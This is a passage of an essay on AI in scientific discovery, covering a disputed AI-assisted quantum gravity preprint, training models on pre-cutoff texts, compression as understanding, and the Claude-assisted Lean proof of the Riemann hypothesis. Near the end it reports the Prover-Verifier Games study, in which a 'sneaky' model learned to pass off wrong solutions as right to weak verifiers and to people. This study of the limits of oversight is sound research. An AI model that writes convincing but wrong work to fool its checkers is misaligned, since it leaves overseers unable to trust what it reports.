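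Choosing a good problem for a model takes skill. Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, picked one about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. His collaborators had been unable to solve it, but they understood it well enough to state it clearly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with "a creative person". The physicists then spent a week checking the result by hand and writing it up.

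Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used Astra to work outside his usual expertise. He chose the long-standing problem of how to represent certain particles, including those in the Standard Model, on a grid of points so that physicists can calculate with them. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit writes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig proposed a strategy and revised it with Astra and outside experts, and that Astra led the proof.

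It is hard to tell from these cases whether models choose badly or people rarely let them choose. Anthropic's agents picked out a promising oddity among 200,000 enzyme genes, although the company had told them where to look. OpenAI's model proved an apparently major result about logic circuits as a step in another paper without pointing out its importance. Gowers thinks models also lack a "nose" for which approaches are making progress. Researchers could test a model's judgment directly by asking it to rank a field's open questions and waiting, possibly for decades, to see which proved fruitful.

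### Asking a model to rediscover the past

Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on old texts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Willison quotes his question from a report on talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). According to *Introducing talkie*, the developers trained the model on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from English texts published before 1931.

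In such a test, researchers would train the model on dated texts, teach it to answer questions, show it puzzles that were known at the time, and ask for a theory. Mercury's orbit, for example, shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. The model would therefore start with two of his main ideas, but would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the equations that govern it.

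Talkie's training texts end too late to test whether it could rediscover relativity, but researchers could test it on nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. GPT-1900 is a smaller model, with 3.29 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes training stages that start with pre-1900 texts and end with reinforcement learning for "discovery". No project of this kind seems to have reported a clear rediscovery of a major theory.

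If a model trained only on text from before relativity failed to discover the theory, we could conclude little about larger models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether models free of later knowledge can reason as well as those trained on the modern web. If a model can't solve ordinary mechanics problems, its failure to find relativity doesn't show that AI lacks originality.

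Success could be the result of leakage, which is later knowledge getting into the model. A scanned edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. GPT-1900's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and its developer had to train a cleaner version. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out that later knowledge can also enter through the examples that teach a model to answer questions, and it screens them even for indirect references to subjects that became important only after the cutoff. Reinforcement learning can also cause leakage. If the grader rewards answers for coming closer to relativity, the training will teach the model the theory.

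*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leakage using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can describe events after its cutoff, some later text must have got into its training data. Failure to describe them is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures how improbable accounts of each year's events are under a classical Chinese model. The results form "a ramp, not a step", and the ramp starts before 1840, partly because the court chronicles that dominate the later training texts stop in 1820. A nominal cutoff therefore doesn't show exactly what a model could have learned. These tests are also better at detecting leaked events than leaked ideas, which may have no date or name attached.

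Using a modern model avoids the shortage of old text but makes leakage harder to rule out. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, but a model might still recognise the problem. Other studies test models on research that appeared after their training cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it names something released after the cutoff that the model couldn't have invented independently. This rule avoids counting genuine predictions as leaks, but it will miss cases where a model learned the later idea and describes it in other words.

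### The quantum gravity preprint

The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak into a model's training data, and quantum gravity is a popular choice for a test of this kind. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch in September 2025 about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did it. Deutsch agreed that this would count as artificial general intelligence.

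In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, a preprint dated 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. General relativity describes gravity as curved spacetime, but the usual way of combining it with quantum mechanics produces infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts with a region of spacetime whose boundary follows rays of light. He solves some of Einstein's equations on this boundary, then turns the quantities that remain free into quantum ones, without choosing a background spacetime in advance.

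He reports a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, where expanding in powers of the gravitational constant gives an infinity. A simple integral (not from the preprint) shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ d*x* / [*x*(1 + *gx*)] = ln(1 + 1/*g*)

For *g* = 0.01 the answer is about 4.6. But if we expand in powers of *g* before integrating, the leading term is the integral of 1/*x*, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran also derives the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations as an approximation. He credits "several of the calculations and proofs" to months of collaboration with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens.

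Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied a day later in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". One of his objections to the general approach is that one classical theory can lead to several incompatible quantum theories, because the order in which we multiply two quantities matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics. He says the paper sidesteps some of the old problems and assumes others away or doesn't mention them.

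A critical review summarised in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects that the preprint doesn't prove that a consistent theory can satisfy all its axioms, one of which is general relativity's requirement that laws not depend on the choice of coordinates. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the preprint itself describes one important step as heuristic, and that the theory offers nothing physicists can currently measure. It also notes that Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

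Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports other reactions. Woit says he has looked through thousands of papers making similar claims and that none held up. He has been more welcoming to Craig's work, so he isn't dismissing all physics done with AI. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, says the preprint contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. Farmer had argued five days earlier, in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), that any candidate theory must also be tested against data that nobody has collected yet. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was impressed by the amount of work, which he thinks would have taken years without AI.

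If the technical objections are right, the preprint falls well short of a theory of quantum gravity, though its individual calculations could still be useful. A few days of comment are not enough to judge the value of an 83-page paper, and no Lean proof could show that its physical assumptions describe our universe.

Even if the theory succeeded, it would be weak evidence that Astra can form new concepts. The acknowledgements credit the model with calculations and proofs, not with the central approach. When describing another project in October, Chandrasekaran said the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether results matter, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). Many of the theory's ingredients also already existed. In July, *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026)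 took a step towards quantising similar boundary data, using approximations that Chandrasekaran tries to avoid.

In an earlier case, GPT-5 did supply the central idea, for a published paper by the physicist Stephen Hsu that Woit discusses in another post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Oppenheim judged the paper to be nonsense. If models make it easy to develop a bad idea into a long, technical paper, specialists will have to spend more time judging such papers.

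### Recombination and originality

Many critics say AI only recombines existing ideas. The 2026 results in mathematics mostly extended known methods. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* finds "little in the way of the new ideas that will be necessary" in OpenAI's Yang–Mills material.

The usual reply is that most human discovery is recombination too. Plate tectonics combined Alfred Wegener's idea of drifting continents with later evidence that the sea floor spreads. Einstein built general relativity using geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers and found that the most highly cited work tended to combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones.

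This reply shows that recombination can be original, but not that AI recombines well. Ten thousand ideas form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and nearly all of these combinations are useless. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that invention consists largely of choosing the few useful ones. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study proposed sensible ideas but were bad at judging which ones to keep, so better judgment might increase their originality more than extra ideas would.

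Some discoveries also require scientists to give up something that nearly everyone believes. Einstein had to abandon the assumption that all observers share the same time. Training a model to predict human writing pushes it towards common assumptions, which may make them harder to abandon. Reinforcement learning can push a model away from them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had trained by playing many games against itself, beat a Go champion with the help of a move that experts thought a human would almost never play.

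But scientists may need decades to tell whether a new concept is useful, whereas a game of Go has a winner within hours. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it for about half a century, partly because he had no convincing mechanism. If a model had made the same proposal, a grader relying on the expert opinion of the time would probably have marked it down, and training would have made the model less likely to suggest similar ideas.

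## Condensing knowledge, and whether it shows understanding

A good new concept makes a science shorter to state. Plate tectonics, for example, let geologists work out from one map of moving plates much of what they had previously learned as separate facts. Some philosophers and mathematicians go further and hold that understanding a subject is the same as compressing it. If they are right, we could measure an AI system's understanding by how far it can shorten a body of knowledge.

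### Description length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out a way to measure how far data can be compressed. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A billion digits of π look random, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their complexity is tiny. A billion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every piece of data.

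Statisticians therefore use a practical relative, *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It scores a hypothesis *H* about data *D* by adding two lengths, and the lowest total wins:

L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*)

L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. L(*D*|*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis, so it covers whatever the hypothesis gets wrong or leaves open.

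Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 observations and records each one in 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. Someone then finds a law that takes 200 bits to state and predicts each observation so closely that a 3-bit correction is enough. The law and the corrections together take 3,200 bits. The table adds two worse hypotheses, also invented.

| Hypothesis | L(*H*) | L(*D*\|*H*) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
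| None, just list the data | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Crude law, 9-bit corrections | 50 | 9,000 | 9,050 |
| Good law, 3-bit corrections | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Huge formula that fits every point exactly | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |

The huge formula does worse because it only moves the data into the hypothesis, much as a student memorizes answers. The good law takes 200 bits to state and saves 17 bits per observation, so it gives a net saving only with twelve or more observations.

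Chaitin applied this to science. In his view, a theory is a program that calculates the observations, and it explains them only if it is much shorter than they are. His slogan was that comprehension is compression. He traced the idea to Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that some curve passes through any scatter of ink spots, so a rule means something only if it is simple. Chaitin also proved that mathematics contains infinitely many facts that cannot be derived from any theory shorter than the facts themselves.

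In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave the thesis a form that fits people better. On his account, someone who understands a thing has a compact mental representation of it, a kernel, from which she can generate the information she needs. She understands it better than someone else does if she can generate more useful information from a smaller kernel. The chemists who look at a structural formula and predict a reaction do something like this.

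### Why a text predictor is a compressor

Language models connect with this theory more directly than one might expect. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit a text. At each word the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a standard method called arithmetic coding can send the actual word at a cost of about

−log₂(*p*) bits

where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A word that the model thought 94% likely costs about a tenth of a bit, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs ten bits. The first stage of training minimises exactly this total, so a developer who trains a model to predict text is also training a compressor.

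Language models can compress more than text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress fragments of photographs to 43% of their original size. The image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%.

This comparison leaves out L(*H*). Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than most files anyone would want to compress with it. Sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by starting with the same untrained network and training it on the text as it arrives. The sender then has to supply only the training program, which is short, and the bits needed to encode each piece of text given the network's predictions at that point. By this measure, a network that learns quickly gives a short description, however many weights it has.

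In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested how well compression tracks ability. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models needed to encode fresh web text, code and mathematics papers, then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas, so models that needed fewer bits nearly always scored better.

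The study is now dated because it covered base models, which had learned only to predict text, and much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. That training can raise a model's scores without making it any better at predicting ordinary writing. We also can't tell from a correlation across models what kind of knowledge makes the compression possible. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network predicted the motion of planets very accurately, so L(*D*|*H*) was very small, but its knowledge was not organised around Newton's law, which would have allowed a very small L(*H*) too.

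### Short descriptions that explain nothing

The shortest description of something may be unreadable or take too long to use. If a theorem has a proof in Lean, a simple program can find one by running Lean's checker on every possible text, in order of length, and printing the first that proves the theorem. In Kolmogorov's sense this program is a complete description of the proof it prints, and if that proof is long, the program is much shorter. But an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10^2,000 texts of a thousand characters, so the program couldn't reach a proof of that length in any practical amount of time. Reading the program would also teach someone nothing about why the theorem holds.

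Most computers can compress a textbook to perhaps a third of its size, but nobody can read the compressed copy until a program restores the original. Good textbooks contain a lot of redundancy, such as a definition followed by two examples, because it makes it easier for readers to work out what matters.

Wilkenfeld's version escapes both cases because it requires that people be able to use the kernel, and nobody could generate useful information from a zipped file in her head. But then that ability accounts for much of the understanding that the thesis attributed to compression. It seems safer to treat compression as evidence of understanding than as its definition. A short theory that predicts a lot is hard to get by luck or by rote, so somebody who produces one probably understands something.

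### What a summary should keep

Compressing data also differs from summarising it. A compression program has to return every bit and treats them all as equally important. Someone summarising a clinical trial has to choose the few details to keep. Shortening "The drug reduced pain in 40 men over six weeks" to "the drug reduces pain" removes only a few words, but a doctor who reads only the shorter version may give the drug to women for years.

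Language models have tended to drop those few words. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, for example because the model had replaced "patients in this study" with patients in general, changed past tense to present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Most of the models broadened conclusions even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

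Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries of the same medical papers. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of percentages is smaller. If 10% of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalisation, for example, about 35% of the models' would.

Two findings count against the idea that the fault simply goes away as models improve. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and a prompt that asked for accuracy made overgeneralising about twice as likely as a plain request for a summary. However, the measure depends on wording, a scientist might defend some of the broader claims on other grounds, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Later tests have been less direct, but the specialists who judged McGuire's six tools in 2026 found a related fault, which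 was that the syntheses sometimes exaggerated how much researchers agreed.

A summary that overclaims is usually shorter than one that doesn't, so rewarding a system for brevity would make it overclaim more unless something also checked what it left out. A proof checker such as Lean can do this mechanically for a shortened proof, but there is no mechanical check for a summary of a medical paper.

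### The proof of 20 November

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that they worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, using an internal version of the model. Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

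*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 Lean files that had no accompanying paper. The archive contains about 17 million lines and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Its five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

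The outline of the argument is surprisingly easy to state. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, divides it into one hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The estimate concerns sums like this one, which compares the primes up to *x* with a smooth prediction:

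*G*(*x*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*x*/*n* − 1) − *x* ln *x* + (1 + γ)*x*

The sum runs over the whole numbers *n* up to *x*. Λ(*n*) is ln *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. For *x* = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the smooth terms subtract 7.25, leaving 1.86.

Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to *G*, and the wave's height grows like *x*^β, where β is the zero's horizontal position. If the hypothesis is true, every β is ½, and *G* stays within about 0.046√*x* of a constant. A single zero at β = 0.6 would add a wave that eventually becomes far larger than √*x*. At *x* = 10³⁰, *x*^0.6 is a thousand times √*x*.

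So it is enough to show that such sums never rise far above √*x*. The proof establishes this upper bound for certain weighted combinations of the sums, over stretches of numbers as far out as one likes. No lower bound is needed, because a growing wave would eventually exceed the upper one. This rules out zeros to the right of the line, and because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs, it also rules out zeros to the left.

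Proving the ceiling is the hard part. Maier traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov, who used polynomials to prove an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes 20 times over at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 50 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The length of the chain grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum, so a sum over the first million numbers needs about a thousand links.

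### Who checked it

Volunteers started checking the code within hours. They already had a list of questions, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

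Alpöge had not written the formal statement himself. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. Using the existing statement rules out the easiest way to cheat, which is to prove a statement that only looks like the hypothesis.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 modules compiled, and they used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda then accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because programmers who work separately in different languages are unlikely to make the same mistake.

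On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Two of the proof checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the full statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). The volunteers didn't have to compare the code with a written proof, because Alpöge had released none. Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers.

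The certificate made the theorem usable at once. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an existing Lean file to get Robin's inequality, under which the divisors of any whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* ln ln *n*. They didn't need to know how the proof worked. Maier adds that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end at that point.

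### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke. He explained that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had aimed for length, and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 pages, though MeteoWeb was still repeating the larger one in December. The length of the original is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the mathematics is.

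Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof. Nearly all the rest consisted of tools for that argument, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000 lines. The compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original, which has 17.4 million lines. Sernau compares it with about 15 million lines, which makes it about 200 times shorter. The difference may be due to blank lines, which the count of 76,000 leaves out. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while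 the compact version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer.

Sernau has described the method only briefly. A large formal proof is organized into definitions and modules that build on one another, so the same work can recur unnoticed in many places. His team expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications, and put the result back into definitions and modules. This let them merge steps from different modules. Some parts needed completely new arguments, one of which removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with direction and suggestions from people.

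Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version passed all his checks on 26 November, with six checkers accepting it. Its five theorems are identical to the originals.

The proof could probably be made even shorter than 76,000 lines. IT之家 quotes a disappointed amateur who said he had redone about 70% of it in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. At the same rate, his full version would have been about 50,000 lines.

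Some of this shortening could be clerical, since merging repeated steps takes more patience than insight. But replacing the Vandiver part requires seeing what it was for and finding another way to achieve that. If understanding means the ability to use a body of knowledge, this is decent evidence that Claude understood at least some of the proof. The evidence would be stronger if Sernau had published how much direction people gave Claude.

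### The draft guide and its gaps

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also wrote a working guide to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 164-page first version came out the day after the announcement, and the 265-page second version came out a day later. The guide covers only the zeta function and works out the simplest case of the construction in full.

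Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that Rubinstein presents the basic argument in 15 steps and identifies a central idea, a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by a million and smaller than a million must be zero. Similarly, the proof builds objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large, and this conflict eventually yields the exponent ½.

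The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which Rubinstein labels (M), and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He is open about not proving (M), which is the ceiling on the prime sums. He reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright, and notes which inputs come from the Lean code. A reader of the guide can therefore learn why the ceiling matters and what would be enough to establish it, but still has to rely on the machine for the claim that it holds.

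Olga Holtz of Berkeley made a far more drastic cut in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which derives the hypothesis from an average of a prime sum taken only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She shows that any zero off the critical line would still leave a trace in this sample. According to MeteoWeb, she wrote the six-page note with ChatGPT's help, and the sample at each fourth power *j*⁴ gets a weight of 4*j*³, roughly the gap to the next one. She states in the abstract that she does not derive the arithmetic bound.

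A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević instead set out to turn the whole proof into prose. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, several dozen AI agents worked on this for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. Slijepčević says that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within a day of the announcement, but that they covered only the easiest 15% to 20% of the proof. The rest was mostly the tower of theta lifts, where he thinks the most valuable ideas are. The work also showed that key steps rely on results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names don't appear in the code.

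| Version | Length | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | 17 million lines | Nothing, formally |
| Readable Lean proof, 25 November | 300,000 lines | Nothing, formally |
| Compact Lean proof, 25 November | 76,000 lines | Nothing, formally |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's prose version, by 30 November | 1,155 pages | Independent human review |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
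| Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | The whole arithmetic bound |

Every version short enough to read in a week omits the part that made the problem hard.

### A checked proof, a short proof and an idea

Producing a checked proof, finding a short one and stating the idea behind it are separate achievements. Alpöge and Claude produced a checked proof, and within a day nobody had much reason to doubt it. Sernau's team produced a comparatively short one. The idea has been only partly stated in a way that lets a mathematician see why the theorem is true and try the method elsewhere.

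Being able to read a proof is different from knowing that it is correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had sent Vakil problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Torres also reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were and put Alpöge's Lean-only proof last.

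Shortening the code did not mean that people understood it either. IT之家 notes that when the compact version appeared, no mathematician had read it through. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that a short computer proof is still not an argument written for people. A line of Lean may call a search procedure that tries hundreds of facts until one works, which saves space but doesn't explain the step to the reader.

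AI got further with the code than with the idea, probably because the code is easier to check. A program can count lines and confirm that the theorems still hold, so Claude could try a simplification, see whether it worked and try again. Developers could also train a model on the results of these checks. No program can confirm that a paragraph captures the idea of a proof, or that a summary has kept the right 1%. Mathematicians have to read the text and try to use it, which takes weeks.

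On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to a wider family of zeta functions, an early sign that a person or an AI system can already use the method. Extending the proof requires more than the theorem itself, which was all the volunteers needed for Robin's inequality. Root.cz cautions that the extension assumes three outside results as axioms, and that people still had to confirm that the code states those results correctly.

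In December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times. Slijepčević estimates that a professional could now read and check all of it, but would probably need several years. He believes a much more elegant proof exists, and hopes that ideas now hard to find in this one will fill the gaps in some of the attractive partial proofs mathematicians already have.

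He may be right, but a theorem doesn't have to have a short explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their strategy was to show that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list, and that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample. But the list had nearly 2,000 entries, and a computer had to check them. Twenty years later another team had cut it to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. After half a century, nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand.

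## Explaining knowledge to people

Few mathematicians doubted the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, but many were unhappy with it. The American geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that they wanted to understand why the theorem holds as well as know that it does. He thought mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly. He compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers sometimes did before finding they had no use for the list.

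*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget he was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for announcing a major theorem without ever publishing a full proof. Their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* praised his essay but complained that it steered away from their main concern, a reliable proof in the written record. Lean can now supply much of that reliability, but not the understanding that Thurston wanted.

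### What explaining takes

An explainer has to know what the audience already knows. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could convey some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. The reverse was true of other parts, so no single text could have been the best explanation for both groups.

The explainer also has to decide what to leave out. Thurston compares a mathematical paper to a new toaster with a 16-page manual. Someone who understands toasters plugs it in without reading the manual, and a specialist looks for the paper's idea and skips the formal details around it. An explainer writing for specialists needs to know which few lines contain the idea.

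The order in which people learn ideas also matters. Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, a speed and the best straight-line approximation. He jokes that the 37th entry would describe it as a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". That description is correct but useless to anyone who has not already learned several of the others.

Finally, the explainer needs to check whether the explanation worked. Thurston says one specialist can often explain the solution to a problem to another in minutes, while a talk on the same proof takes an hour and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and interrupt, so the speaker can spend the time on whatever the listener finds difficult. A chatbot can also hold a conversation, for as long as the reader wants, but it usually receives only what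 the reader types, and readers won't ask about something they don't realise they have missed.

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, describe what happens when researchers skip this work. Poor exposition, half-digested ideas and bad notation pile up, and every newcomer has to struggle through them. If an author spends effort *a* on explaining and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* on understanding, the total is

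*a* + *bN*

An author who spends 40 extra hours explaining their work clearly, and saves each of 500 readers two hours, has saved 960 hours overall. Few researchers do this, and Olah and Carter attribute that to a lack of jobs and recognition for it.

An AI system could make *a* much smaller and so greatly reduce research debt. But Olah and Carter warn that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They add that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could.

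### Three hypotheses

If that is also true of machines, their explanations should improve as their understanding does. There are at least two reasons to doubt this. Developers train models mainly on checkable answers, and they have no comparable check for explanations. Models may also come to think in concepts that people don't have.

| Hypothesis | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Explaining improves with understanding | Models that solve harder problems also teach people more, without special training |
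| Explaining lags behind | Models get better at solving faster than they get better at explaining, and training them to be readable narrows the gap |
| Explaining drifts out of reach | Models explain textbook material well but their own best results badly, and extra effort on the writing doesn't help |

More than one of these could be true, perhaps in different fields. A lag and a drift would look the same to someone struggling with an unreadable paper. We can tell them apart only by making a serious attempt to rewrite the paper. If the rewrite succeeds, the ideas were within human reach and had just been badly explained.

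A lag is plausible because feedback on explanations is slow. To find out whether an explanation of a theorem works, a developer needs someone with the right background to spend an hour on it and then take a test. That person can't then test a second explanation, because they are no longer new to the theorem. Asking people which explanation they prefer is much quicker, but they may prefer one that is pleasant to read and teaches them little.

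### Accuracy against readability

In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that rewarding models only for correct answers made their written solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models this way on grade-school mathematics problems. People with limited time to judge whether the solutions were right made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

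The researchers then trained three models against one another. A small "verifier" learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Because the verifier was much weaker than the other two, the helpful model had to write solutions that a weak reader could check. People also found its solutions easier to judge as training went on, although no person had taken part in the training.

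But making the helpful model's solutions readable limited its accuracy gain to about half that of a model trained only for correct answers. The sneaky model also got better at fooling people, so a convincing solution may still be wrong.

The experiment is good evidence for a lag, at least in the models of the time, and it shows that training can reduce one. It provides little evidence about drift, because people already have all the ideas in grade-school arithmetic. Newer models also usually write their reasoning separately from their reply, so developers can let the reasoning become messy without necessarily making the reply hard to follow. Finally, a reader can easily check every line of a solution without seeing why anyone would have thought of it.

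### The unit distance proof

The best-documented attempt to make an AI proof readable concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If we place *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

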